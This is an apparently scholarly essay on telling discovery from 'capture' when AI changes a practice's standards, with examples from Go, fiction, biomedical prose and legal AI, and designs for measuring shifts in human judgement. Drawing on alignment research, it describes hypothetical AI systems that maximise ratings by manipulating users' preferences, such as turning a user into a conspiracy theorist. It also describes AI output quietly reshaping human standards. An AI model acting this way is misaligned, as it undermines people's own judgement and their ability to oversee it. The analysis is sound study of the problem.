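# Discovery or Capture: Judging Whether AI-Driven Change in a Practice's Standards Is Improvement

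## Two explanations for a changed standard

Players, scientists, doctors and artists share standards for telling good work from bad, and AI systems have become one cause of revisions to those standards. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. For generations, teachers warned pupils against invading a corner in the first moves of a game, at a spot called the 3-3 point. The invader gains a few points but gives the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its successors invaded the corner early and often. Professionals took up the move, and many of them now play openings that their own teachers would have called mistakes.

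Two explanations fit this change. The programs may have found something true about Go that human players had missed. Or professionals may have come to admire the move because the strongest programs played it, and would have come to admire some other move just as readily. In Go, the results of games are strong evidence about which explanation is right, but few activities have such a test. If readers, editors and prize juries come to prefer the kind of novel that a language model writes well, no comparable result can show whether the new preference is an improvement, and the people best placed to judge are the ones whose taste has changed.

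### What a practice is

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) defines a practice as a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity". People in a practice pursue the goods that belong to it by trying to meet its standards of excellence. These standards are "partially definitive" of the activity, so someone who ignored all the standards of chess would be doing something else rather than playing chess badly. Through this pursuit, human powers to achieve excellence and human ideas of what the activity is for "are systematically extended". Chess, farming, physics and painting are practices under this definition, but tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and bricklaying are not.

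MacIntyre explained these goods with a story about a clever seven-year-old who wants candy and has no interest in chess. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy to play a weekly game, and another fifty cents' worth for winning. While candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. In time, with luck, the child comes to care about chess itself, including the particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination it develops. After that, the child would only be defeating himself or herself by cheating. Candy is an external good, like money or prestige, because there is always some other way to get it. The skill and imagination are internal goods because they come only from playing chess or a very similar game.

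The main difficulty is that only people with experience of a practice can recognise its internal goods. MacIntyre writes that those who lack that experience "are incompetent thereby as judges of internal goods". When a group may have fooled itself, the usual remedy is to ask an outsider, but here the only competent judges are the insiders who may have fooled themselves.

Pointing out that the standard has moved doesn't help either, because on MacIntyre's account standards do move. A newcomer has to accept the best standards reached so far to learn to hear a late Bartók quartet. But those standards remain open to criticism, and the history of a practice changes even its goals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* also takes the last clause of his definition to mean that when people achieve excellence, they extend the shared understanding of what excellence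 in the practice is.

MacIntyre's own example is portrait painting. In medieval pictures of the saints, the face was an icon and likeness was not a concern. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters made likeness the aim, down to the heavy eyelids and the lines around the mouth. Rembrandt then painted naturalistic portraits that also served as a new kind of icon. A judge who held to the medieval standard would have considered the likeness in the Flemish portraits irrelevant. Standards can therefore be expected to change in a healthy practice, but MacIntyre allowed for sequences of decline as well as progress, so a change in standards does not by itself show whether a practice has improved.

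A practice can change in its methods alone or in its aims as well. Sinnicks (2017) writes in *Moral Education at Work* that a twelfth-century farmer brought to the present would be amazed by how people farm but not by what they are trying to do, whereas a painter of the same century would be amazed by both. This difference matters for judging the influence of AI, because if only the methods have changed, they can still be judged by the old aim. The new Go openings, for example, serve the old aim of winning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* makes a similar observation about chess, where players may have to revise what they know about the game to compete with computers, though the rules stay the same. When the aims of a practice change along with its methods, the standard for judging those methods changes too.

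### Discovery, capture and drift

A change of standard is a *discovery* when it happened because the new way is better. It is *capture* when the standard moved toward what a dominant producer makes well, and would have moved there even if that work were no better. Some changes, like those in hemlines, are *drift* and make the practice neither better nor worse.

Suppose a language model writes most of the short stories that magazines publish, and it happens to be good at smooth endings that tie everything up. Editors read so many of these that a ragged ending starts to look like a fault, and young writers learn from what gets published. This can happen without lies or bribes, and without the model being designed or trying to change the short story. The change in the editors' standard is capture because, if the model had been good at ragged endings, they would now find smooth ones glib.

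Capture, in this sense, is a claim about what caused a standard to change, so a captured practice can still end up with a better standard by luck. Smooth endings might really be an improvement. The magazines would then have gained, but through a process that could just as easily have made their standards worse, and nobody should trust it the next time. A practice can also involve both discovery and capture. Professionals might be right about the corner invasion but merely imitative about some other opening the programs favour. It is therefore safer to judge one standard at a time than to judge Go or fiction as a whole.

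The term is close to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) sets three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, typically simplified or quantified. Third, that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adjusted to their own circumstances. In an interview that Daily Nous reported in *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen described the outcome as "the simplified version takes over".

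Nguyen's favorite example is the law school rankings of *US News and World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, law schools pursued different missions, such as serving the corporate world, legal scholarship, or their local communities, and choosing a school pushed applicants to ask what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants tried to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. Most schools gave up their missions and worked on the factors in the ranking formula, chiefly the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates.

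Value capture in this sense requires a stated, simplified measure. A standard can be captured without one, but only by a producer whose work is so plentiful or so admired that everyone learns from it. The imaginary editors have no score in front of them, and their new taste may be as rich as the old one and as hard to put into words. The two kinds of capture can overlap. If magazines chose stories by a reader-engagement score, and the model happened to be good at raising that score, choosing this way would make the model's strengths part of the standard.

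The two explanations are most alike in what Nguyen calls application capture. An academic still says she cares about truth and understanding, but she now judges an article's success by its citations. Her working criteria have changed, though she describes her values in the same words. The same thing can happen without numbers. A prize jury may praise originality for decades while applying the word to different kinds of books. Asking practitioners whether their standards have changed is therefore a poor way to find out.

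### Why alignment theory has a stake in this

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people want, or have good reason to want. In much of the theory, an advanced AI is a system that picks whatever actions best achieve its goal. Such a system, if given the goal of maximising good mathematics, might seize the planet for computing power. Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) starts from a different picture of rational action, which takes its notion of a practice from MacIntyre. People who care about mathematics try to do it well, and they count on good work to bring about more of it. They do not treat it as a quantity to increase by any means available. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly", which means promoting mathematics mathematically, kindness kindly and honesty honestly.

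The formula works only where a practice meets a causal requirement that Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. Among the actions that belong to the practice, the most excellent must also be roughly the best, in ordinary circumstances, at producing later excellence. Grietzer takes his model from the mathematician Terence Tao, who holds that the best mathematics builds on earlier good work and tends to lead to more of it, often of quite different kinds. The phrase "in ordinary circumstances" excludes cases such as a billionaire promising mathematics 100 billion dollars if the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division would greatly benefit mathematics without being excellent mathematics. The condition also requires excellence to go along with many smaller merits that people can judge one by one, such as elegant proofs and clear exposition.

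For virtues like kindness, which apply in every domain, Grietzer sketches a decision rule. In symbols, the value of an action *a* is

U(*a*) = f(x(*a*)) + g(E[X | *a*])

where x(*a*) rates how kind the action is, and E[X | *a*] is the total kindness to expect from the agent's later actions if it does *a*. Both f and g have upper and lower limits, and the limits on g are tighter. The agent will accept a slightly less kind act now for a large gain in kindness later. But because g can only rise so far, some sacrifices of present kindness are too great for any future gain to justify. An AI with this rule would not plot and deceive today for the sake of a kinder tomorrow.

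Grietzer uses the same structure to make a claim about safety. People who value a practice commit themselves to shaping its future mainly by attempting excellent work, and the practice then selects among the attempts. This commitment limits the ways they will try to influence the practice. Grietzer asks readers to compare a world in which scientists spread what they believe by submitting research with one in which they use propaganda, fraud, threats and bribes. An AI mathematician that followed the formula would want to influence the future only by contributing excellent work to mathematics.

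Grietzer grants that it is hard to say which supporting acts count as doing mathematics, from picking up a pen to harvesting the Earth for computing power. He admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves too. He says the filter does not necessarily stop the worst interventions, but he thinks reliably good ones would be impossible without it.

The decision rule depends entirely on the rating x. The limits on f and g restrict what the agent may give up for the sake of future x, but they don't restrict changes in what earns a high x. An AI that acts only by producing admired work can still change what people admire, without cheating, simply by producing a great deal of it. The filter would still operate, but the AI's output would have helped set its standard.

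### The circularity problem

A difficulty within Grietzer's account makes such a change hard even to describe as a failure. He holds that the succession of norms in a practice, as it develops through sincere attempts at excellence, partly defines the practice's "ultimate" norms. There is something right about this. Nobody in 1300 could have written down the standard that Rembrandt met, and to say what portrait painting was after, one has to point to where it went. But consider what happens when someone uses the idea to judge a change:

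1. The succession of norms in a practice partly defines its ultimate norms.
2. A new norm is an improvement if it brings the practice closer to its ultimate norms.
3. A norm that wins out joins the succession.
4. So the fact that a norm won helps to make it an improvement.

The first premise is Grietzer's. The second is the natural way to apply ultimate norms, though the wording is not his. The word "partly" weakens the conclusion by an unspecified amount. In the extreme case, capture is impossible by definition, and smooth endings count as progress because the editors got used to them.

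In a footnote, Grietzer separates the activities of a practice from the value-judgments people make within it. He says the claim that excellence is the best guide for developing the activities is mainly "true by causation", while the same claim about the value-judgments is mainly "true by definition". In mathematics, then, it is a question of fact whether excellent proofs lead to further theorems, and the answer could be no. But if mathematicians' sense of a good proof has developed through excellent mathematics, then on this view that largely settles whether it has developed as it should. Capture is a change in value-judgments, so it falls under the part of the account that relies on definition instead of evidence.

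The problem could arise in the way Grietzer suggests training such systems. In an appendix, he proposes that a successfully trained AI could become the basis for a new reward model, a program that scores an AI's outputs during training. Human experts would judge the new model to be closer to their concept of the quality in question, and developers should be able to repeat the process. If the AI's work has meanwhile shifted the experts' concept, they may prefer the new reward model for that reason alone, and the next round of training will start from that model.

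Grietzer can reply that a succession of norms counts only if it comes from best efforts at excellence, which would exclude a norm that won through bribery. He adds in another footnote that selection within a practice should stay in close and continuing contact with the ideals of its best-informed members, so survival alone is not enough. This is a good reply, and it rules out the crude view that whatever wins is better.

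It also leaves open whether the AI's work was an attempt at excellence in the first place. A system that learned from people's ratings may have learned to produce whatever raises ratings. Even if every effort was sincere, it does not follow that the new work was selected for its excellence. In the short-story case, the writers and editors all did their honest best, but sheer volume determined the outcome. For the reply to work, the best-efforts condition has to cover the judges as well as the makers. The judges must have preferred the new work for what was good in it and been ready to reject it otherwise. Someone has to investigate each case to find out whether they did, because no definition can show it.

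### Two errors, and an order of work

One possible error is to mistake capture for progress. The damage is hard to see from inside the practice, because newcomers have to take the current standards on trust before they can judge anything. A generation that learned only from the captured canon, the works a practice holds up as its best, would lack the experience to notice what had been lost. Anyone relying on Grietzer's filter would also wrongly believe that it was still restraining the AI.

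The opposite error is to reject progress as capture. If the new Go openings are better, a teacher who forbids them out of loyalty makes pupils more likely to lose. In medicine, the same kind of mistake would harm patients. MacIntyre's respect for tradition does not justify this error, since he holds, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, that a tradition in good order needs continuing argument about how to improve it. Guarding against either error makes the other more likely. The more proof practitioners require before changing a standard, the less capture they will let through, but the more real discoveries they will reject.

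Better evidence lowers both risks, and it makes sense to gather it in a certain order. The first step is to measure how far the standard has moved and how the new work rates by both the old standard and the new one. People who skip this step can argue for years about a change that is smaller than they think, or different from what they think. The next step is to look for an outside check, a result that would stay the same if every member of the practice changed their opinion, such as the score of a Go game. Where such a check exists, it should decide the question, though only for the part of the work it covers. Without one, practitioners have to rely on argument from within the practice, helped by MacIntyre's account of how one tradition can defeat another, and on experiments that show why the judges changed their minds. Some cases will stay open even then, and an editor with many smooth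 endings to consider will still have to decide what to print.

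## Measuring the change by the old standard and by the new one

When people say that AI has changed what counts as good work, they may have noticed a change in output, skill or judgement. Output changes when the works look different from those of ten years ago, skill changes when practitioners become better or worse at producing good work, and judgement changes when practitioners rate the same work differently. Output and skill can each change without judgement changing. Magazines could fill up with smooth endings while every editor still preferred ragged ones, because most of the stories they receive end smoothly. Go players could learn to calculate more accurately by practising against programs and keep all their old opinions about openings. Discovery and capture are explanations of a change in judgement, so choosing between them first requires evidence that judgement changed.

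### What word counts can show

In scientific prose, output has changed greatly, but the question of judgement remains open. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They took 15.1 million English abstracts, dated 2010 to 2024, from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. For each of 26,657 words, they extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected from the trend. During the pandemic, almost all the excess words were about content, such as "remdesivir", but 379 of the 454 excess words in 2024 were matters of style. From the 2024 excess, they calculated that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of that year's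 abstracts.

That number is a lower limit, because an assisted abstract may contain none of the telltale words. A follow-up by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turns the limit into an estimate. Suppose a share β of papers had help from a model. The share of papers containing a marker word, *q*, is then a mixture of its frequency in unassisted and assisted texts:

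*q* = (1 − β) *p*(human) + β *p*(LLM)

Nobody can observe *p*(LLM) directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (*q* − *p*(human)) / (1 − *p*(human)). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts against an expected 33 percent, so a model had helped with at least a quarter of the abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues then pooled enough marker words that almost every assisted text would contain at least one, which brings this lower bound close to the true share. The method gives 89 percent for December 2025 when applied to the full text of about 1.2 million open-access papers.

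An estimate that high doesn't show whether readers think the prose is good. A referee may dislike "crucial" and "comprehensive" and still accept the paper for its data. Kobak and colleagues found fewer traces of language models in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* (7 percent) than in the journal *Sensors* (25 percent). Stricter editors may dislike the style, but their authors may also be better at removing it, or their journals may be slower to publish. The method also cannot distinguish abstracts that a model edited from abstracts whose authors had picked up its vocabulary.

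Speech shows that people's own habits have changed along with their documents, since nobody pastes a chatbot's text into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted talk. They compared each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often with other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 percent more than the comparison predicted. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a similar rise in words such as "significant" in talks at machine-learning conferences.

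Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When they had to choose the better label, they chose the chatbot's on 63 percent of trials. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

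The choice of labels comes closest to showing a change in judgement, and it looks like small-scale capture. The chatbot used a randomly chosen synonym with each person, so those who came to prefer "mug" would have leaned towards "cup" if it had said "cup". Still, a preference between two nouns is much narrower than a standard for good prose. The later history of "delve" shows the risk of treating habit as approval. Once the word became known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models stopped favouring it, its use on the same podcasts fell to 15 percent below the comparison. Someone who had stopped counting in early 2024 might have concluded that taste had changed permanently.

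### Two panels and two sets of works

To detect a change in judgement, researchers have to keep the works fixed and change the judges. They need a fixed collection of works from before the change, called a *reference set*, and a set of new works chosen in the same way. Comparing only classics with last month's submissions, for example, would be unfair. They also need one panel of judges whose taste formed before the change and another whose taste formed after it. Every judge rates works from both sets on the same scale, without knowing who or what made them, or when.

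Suppose the works are short stories and the average scores out of ten come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Old stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Old judges | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| New judges | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If a magazine had only ever had its current judges score its current stories, it would have seen the average rise from 6.0 to 7.5. Both the stories and the judges changed, and we can separate their effects on that 1.5-point rise by replacing one at a time. If the stories are replaced first, the old judges give the new stories 6.8, and the new judges then give them 7.5. The stories account for 0.8 of the rise and the change in the judges' standard for 0.7. But it is just as reasonable to replace the judges first. The new judges give the old stories only 5.0, so the change in standard contributes −1.0 and the new stories then contribute +2.5.

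Both routes are correct and add up to 1.5, but they split the total differently because the panels disagree about how much better the new stories are. The old judges say 0.8 and the new judges say 2.5, so "the contribution of the works" has no definite value until someone chooses which panel to believe. If the new judges had simply scored every story one point lower than the old judges did, the two routes would have given the same split.

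The useful number is 1.7, the difference between 2.5 and 0.8. It measures how far judgement has shifted in favour of new work over old, and it is the same whichever route one takes. Averaging the routes hides this shift, because it attributes 1.65 to the works and minus 0.15 to the standard, as if the standard had barely moved. A gap like this can also appear because the new judges spread their scores more widely, so it is wise to have both panels pick the better of two stories as well.

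Psychologists met the same problem when they asked people to rate themselves. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard's group suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatism. They added a "then-test", asking participants after the course to rate their earlier selves again, and used that rating as the baseline for measuring the benefit. In the story example, this means taking the second route and reporting 2.5. The choice makes sense if the course taught people to see their own dogmatism more clearly. In a practice that may have been captured, it assumes the change was discovery rather than capture, because it measures improvement only by the new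 standard.

Which stories each panel prefers matters more than the size of any one score. In the invented example, both panels prefer the new stories. That is good evidence of improvement, because the old judges never adopted the new standard, so it can't explain their preference. The evidence is weaker if the producer learned from ratings by people like them, since it may have learned to exploit their blind spots. The new panel's much larger preference still needs an explanation, and one possibility is that the practice found something better and then came to overrate it.

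If neither panel prefers the new stories, they probably spread for another reason, such as price or quantity, and the standard has not moved in their favour. Occasionally only the old panel will like them, perhaps because the new judges have grown tired of a style they see everywhere. The hard case is when only the new panel prefers the new stories.

### When the panels disagree

Here is a second invented table.

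| | Old works | New works |
|---|---|---|
| Old judges | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| New judges | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The headline score has risen by 0.5. The works got worse by 1.0 in the old judges' ratings and better by 1.5 in the new judges' ratings. Only people who grew up on the new work prefer it, but that isn't enough to show capture, because any change large enough to alter what people look for will divide the panels this way, whether or not it is an improvement. Medieval icon painters and Rembrandt's contemporaries could have split the same way over naturalistic portraits, as could Go teachers from 2010 and 2020 over games with an early corner invasion. Editors who had simply read too many smooth endings could also have produced this split.

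The table does show what needs explaining. More ratings of the same kind will only measure the disagreement more precisely, but more detailed ratings can narrow down the explanation. In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz distinguished three ways in which a person's standard can change, and *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* uses their scheme. In recalibration, people keep the same idea of quality but use the rating scale differently. In reprioritisation, they give the parts of quality different weights. In reconceptualisation, they redefine quality. Separate scores for plot, style and ending would show whether the new judges see the same features and weigh them differently, or mean something else by "a good ending". People can then argue about whether the new weights correct an old mistake, or run experiments to find out what caused the judges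 to change.

### Whose preferences should count

AI researchers have a formal version of this problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward at each step. The reward function, which scores each step, is normally fixed. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action can therefore be good according to the person's old preferences and bad according to the new ones. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no single way of acting is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach.

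In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate the first exposure at −100, but once converted he would rate each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of the exposure, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, that an AI maximising such ratings will influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the altered preferences yield a higher average reward in the long run.

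They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should judge.

| Objective | Who judges | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so successful manipulation scores well |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | First preferences can get locked in, and influence can still pay |
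| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | It gives up on any better preferences the AI could help them reach, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with an AI that plans one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
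| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and influence away from it can still pay |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could reach | One objection is a veto, so often only inaction qualifies |

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that an AI can still have a reason to influence people under initial reward. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his present wishes will push him into poetry, which will change his preferences, and keep him there even though he is miserable.

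The paper proposes ParetoUD, which allows only behaviour that scores at least as high under every reachable θ as the AI doing nothing. Within that group, it requires behaviour that can't be improved under one θ without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction meets both requirements.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe the changing norms of a group. If it is applied to a practice, the old judges decide under initial reward and the new ones decide under final reward. ParetoUD would require both panels to consent. It could accept the new stories in the first invented table but would have to reject the new works in the second, so it would have rejected naturalistic portraits too. They also note that Bob's story can be retold, with the same mathematical structure, so that the influence seems desirable. If so, no rule based only on the ratings can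 separate good influence from bad.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They treat influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and propose limiting it rather than ruling it out. One of their conditions compares the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor, and caps both the total difference and the change at any one step. This cap would slow good and bad changes alike, but it would still have some value for a practice, since slower change leaves more time to find judges who remember the old standard. Another condition requires that people endorse the outcome from the standpoint of their final preferences, which a thoroughly captured panel would easily do. Kanwal and Tran concede that the problem stays underdetermined until someone says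 which changes count as improvements.

Keeping to the old standard has drawbacks too. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind simulated a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant gradually updates a model of its user's values and pulls the user back towards that model. Meanwhile, the values that suit the society's circumstances keep changing. When the pull was strong and fixed, people adapted too slowly and could get stuck with values that no longer served them. Because the simulated people trust an assistant that agrees with them, user and assistant can go on agreeing while the values they share become outdated. Assistants that adjusted the strength of their pull did better.

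This is a fair warning against treating the old panel as a permanent final authority. But Tomašev and colleagues can tell adaptation from error because the simulation contains a set of best values for each moment, fixed by circumstances and independent of what anyone thinks. A practice such as fiction may have no such set.

### What can spoil the comparison

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it overlooks people's ordinary inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. Judges of fiction may well be no more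 consistent. If an old judge and a new judge disagree about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers, their disagreement is not evidence that their standards differ. Each panel should therefore rate some works twice.

Old judges are also hard to find. Someone who began editing in 1995 has probably read a lot of AI-assisted prose since 2023, and the chatbot experiment suggests that such people would not notice its effect on them. Holzwarth and colleagues have the same problem, because their baseline for human writing becomes less reliable as writers absorb the models' style. The best remedy is to collect ratings before the change, which is still possible in practices that AI has not yet reached. Otherwise, researchers can record how much AI work each old judge has read and check whether those who have read the most now judge more like the new panel.

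Records of past decisions can sometimes replace living judges. In *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) gathered 360 volumes of poetry that prominent periodicals had reviewed between 1820 and 1919, and 360 drawn mostly at random from a digital library. They trained a statistical model to tell the two groups apart by word frequencies alone, and it was right 77.5 percent of the time, or 79.2 percent when they also accounted for publication date. A model trained on any quarter of the century did almost as well on the rest. The differences between poetry that periodicals noticed and poetry they ignored had hardly changed, although literary histories describe poetic revolutions in this period. New volumes mostly exaggerated features that had already brought prestige.

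A fixed measure like this cannot shift with anyone's taste. It is also crude, because it ignores word order and was trained on which books got reviewed, including those the reviewers hated. A language model could score well on it by imitating the right vocabulary, so it is more useful for tracking how human taste has changed than for rating AI work.

If the old stories in a reference set are also in a language model's training data, the model may imitate them closely, and old judges who praise the imitations will seem to be endorsing something new. Human judges may also recognise famous works and then no longer be rating blind. Part of the set should therefore stay unpublished. A magazine's files of old submissions would be a good source, provided nobody has put them online.

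The panels may also differ in skill. Old judges usually have more years of practice, while new judges may have trained with better tools, so a disagreement that looks like a change of standard may only mean that one panel notices more. To check for this, researchers can match the judges by experience. They can also plant errors that are faults under both standards, such as a character who dies in one chapter and speaks in the next, and count how many each panel catches. In Go, they can run a better test by showing both panels positions from the middle of finished games and asking who went on to win.

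## Which practices have a check outside their own judgement

A practice has an outside check if some of its results would be the same even if everyone in the practice changed their mind. When two panels of Go players predict the winner from the middle of a finished game, their predictions can be compared with who actually won, whatever either panel thinks of the moves. Two panels of editors who disagree about smooth endings have no such result to settle the question.

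### Rules, opinions and results

A practice has a check outside its own judgement if its results would stay the same when everyone in it reversed their opinions, with the work and the rules held fixed. The rules have to be held fixed because they can be conventions, as they are in Go. If all players agreed tomorrow that the smaller territory wins, the same final positions would have different winners. Under the existing rules, though, a finished game would keep its winner even if every Go player now had the opposite opinion of every move in it, because counting territory requires no opinion about the moves. A prize for a novel fails this test. If the jurors' opinions of the books were reversed, a different author may well win, even with the same shortlist and the same rule that a majority of the jury decides.

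The Go result and the prize are both objective facts, but they come about in different ways. The philosopher John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives a baseball score as an example of an objective fact. Scores exist only because people collectively accept the rules of baseball, yet anyone who thinks the other team won is "simply mistaken". It is just as objective a fact that a certain novel won a certain prize, but the prize depends on opinions about merit, whereas the score depends on runs. Citation counts and sales figures are exact numbers, but like the prize they depend on opinion, since they would change if scientists or readers changed their minds about what deserves attention.

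A practice in which an official has the last word may or may not have an outside check. A baseball umpire's call may be final and still wrong, because the ball either crossed the plate or did not. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart contrasted ordinary games with one of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer decides. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, stresses that Hart thought judges have some discretion but that law is not such a game. A literary prize is much closer to one. Its jurors can be lazy or corrupt, but there is no equivalent of a replay to show that they picked the wrong book.

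Even the best outside check can show only which methods better achieve a given aim, not whether a change of aim is an improvement. Measuring how closely a Flemish portrait resembled its sitter would not have shown whether painters ought to care about likeness. Searle argues that the heart has the function of pumping blood only because people value life and survival. If they thought the most important thing in the universe was to glorify God with a thumping noise, thumping would be its function. Likewise, the number of patients who die would stay the same if every doctor changed their mind, but a lower number is better only because people share a wish to live.

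### Four groups

In some practices, a result shows whether the work is good. In others, outcomes show this, but only after years or with a lot of noise. Many practices have an outside check for only one part of the work, and a few rely entirely on trained judgement. The table sorts fifteen practices by what would stay the same if everyone's opinion changed.

| Group | Practice | Would stay the same | Could change with opinion |
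|---|---|---|---|
| A result decides | Go | Who won the game | Which win was the most beautiful |
| A result decides | Chess | Who won the game | Whether a sacrifice was elegant |
| A result decides | Forecasting | Whether the event happened | Which events were worth forecasting |
| A result decides | Proof-checking | Whether each step follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem was worth proving |
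| Outcomes decide slowly or noisily | Medicine | How many patients survived | How to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one |
| Outcomes decide slowly or noisily | Engineering | Whether the bridge stood for fifty years | Whether it suits the valley |
| Outcomes decide slowly or noisily | Teaching | What pupils can do years later | What they ought to have learned |
| A check covers only part | Mathematics as a whole | Whether a proof is valid | Whether it is deep |
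| A check covers only part | Science | Whether a prediction came true | Whether the question mattered |
| A check covers only part | Software | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether another programmer can follow it |
| A check covers only part | Translation | Whether a date or a sentence is missing | Whether the voice is right |
| A check covers only part | Legal drafting | Whether the deadlines and cross-references agree | Whether "reasonable" was the right word to use |
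| Only trained judgement | Poetry | Whether a sonnet has fourteen lines | Whether it is any good |
| Only trained judgement | Painting | Whether the pigment fades | Whether the picture is worth keeping |
| Only trained judgement, on some views | Philosophy | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises | Whether the premises are plausible |

Noise alone does not disqualify a check. Suppose someone has *N* candidate treatments, or programs, or bridge designs, and keeps the one that scores highest on an imperfect test. If true quality and test scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the expected quality of the chosen candidate is

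ρ × E[max *N*]

where E[max *N*] is what a perfect test would achieve, in standard deviations above the average. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares this formula with a simulation. With 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the imperfect test achieved 50.2 percent of the perfect test's gain. Noisy outcomes like those in medicine still point the right way on average, though practitioners improve more slowly by following them. The formula assumes that no candidate has been designed to exploit the test's mistakes, and that assumption often fails once developers train an AI on the test.

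### Disputed cases

Law is the hardest practice to place. According to *What's in a Game?* (Kwak, 2017), the legal scholar Edward Rubin held that a practice must ultimately decide what is valid by judgement, and perhaps intuition, rather than by fixed rules. On his view, legal work belongs near poetry. Hart would have replied that lawyers usually settle whether something is valid law by applying rules, and need judgement mainly in hard cases.

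*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a recent proposal for training legal AI, follows Hart's side of the argument. It describes a system in which a language model translates statutes into a formal programming language and a separate program checks the result. The outcome can then serve as a training reward. According to the paper, the checker can guarantee that answers about filing deadlines, tax sums and eligibility follow from the formalised rules. For questions such as whether a restriction is proportionate, it can certify only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps are validly linked. The approach has some practical support. Catala, the language it extends, helped reveal a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits.

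Heydari and Leowald consider two objections. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that judges' politics and prejudices had shaped the law more than logic had, and Ronald Dworkin thought that finding the law means interpreting what justifies it. If either is right, a formal version of the written rules seems to leave out what actually decides cases. Heydari and Leowald answer that much of legal practice is determinate once the rules are settled, however that happens, and that precedent may reduce what is left undecided. If a court has ruled that a moped is a "vehicle" because it is powered and dangerously fast, even though people ride it for fun, a later court has to treat a motorised scooter the same way. But a judge is still free to decide whether an ambulance is a vehicle, because no earlier court has weighed its emergency purpose.

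This is a good answer to the claim that legal work cannot be checked at all. But the precedents are themselves past judgements. A program can check whether a ruling is consistent with them, but not whether the earlier courts chose well. Letting a language model translate the statute into a program is also risky, because a well-formed program can still misstate the statute. Legal drafting therefore has a partial check, and how much it covers will vary from tax law to constitutional law.

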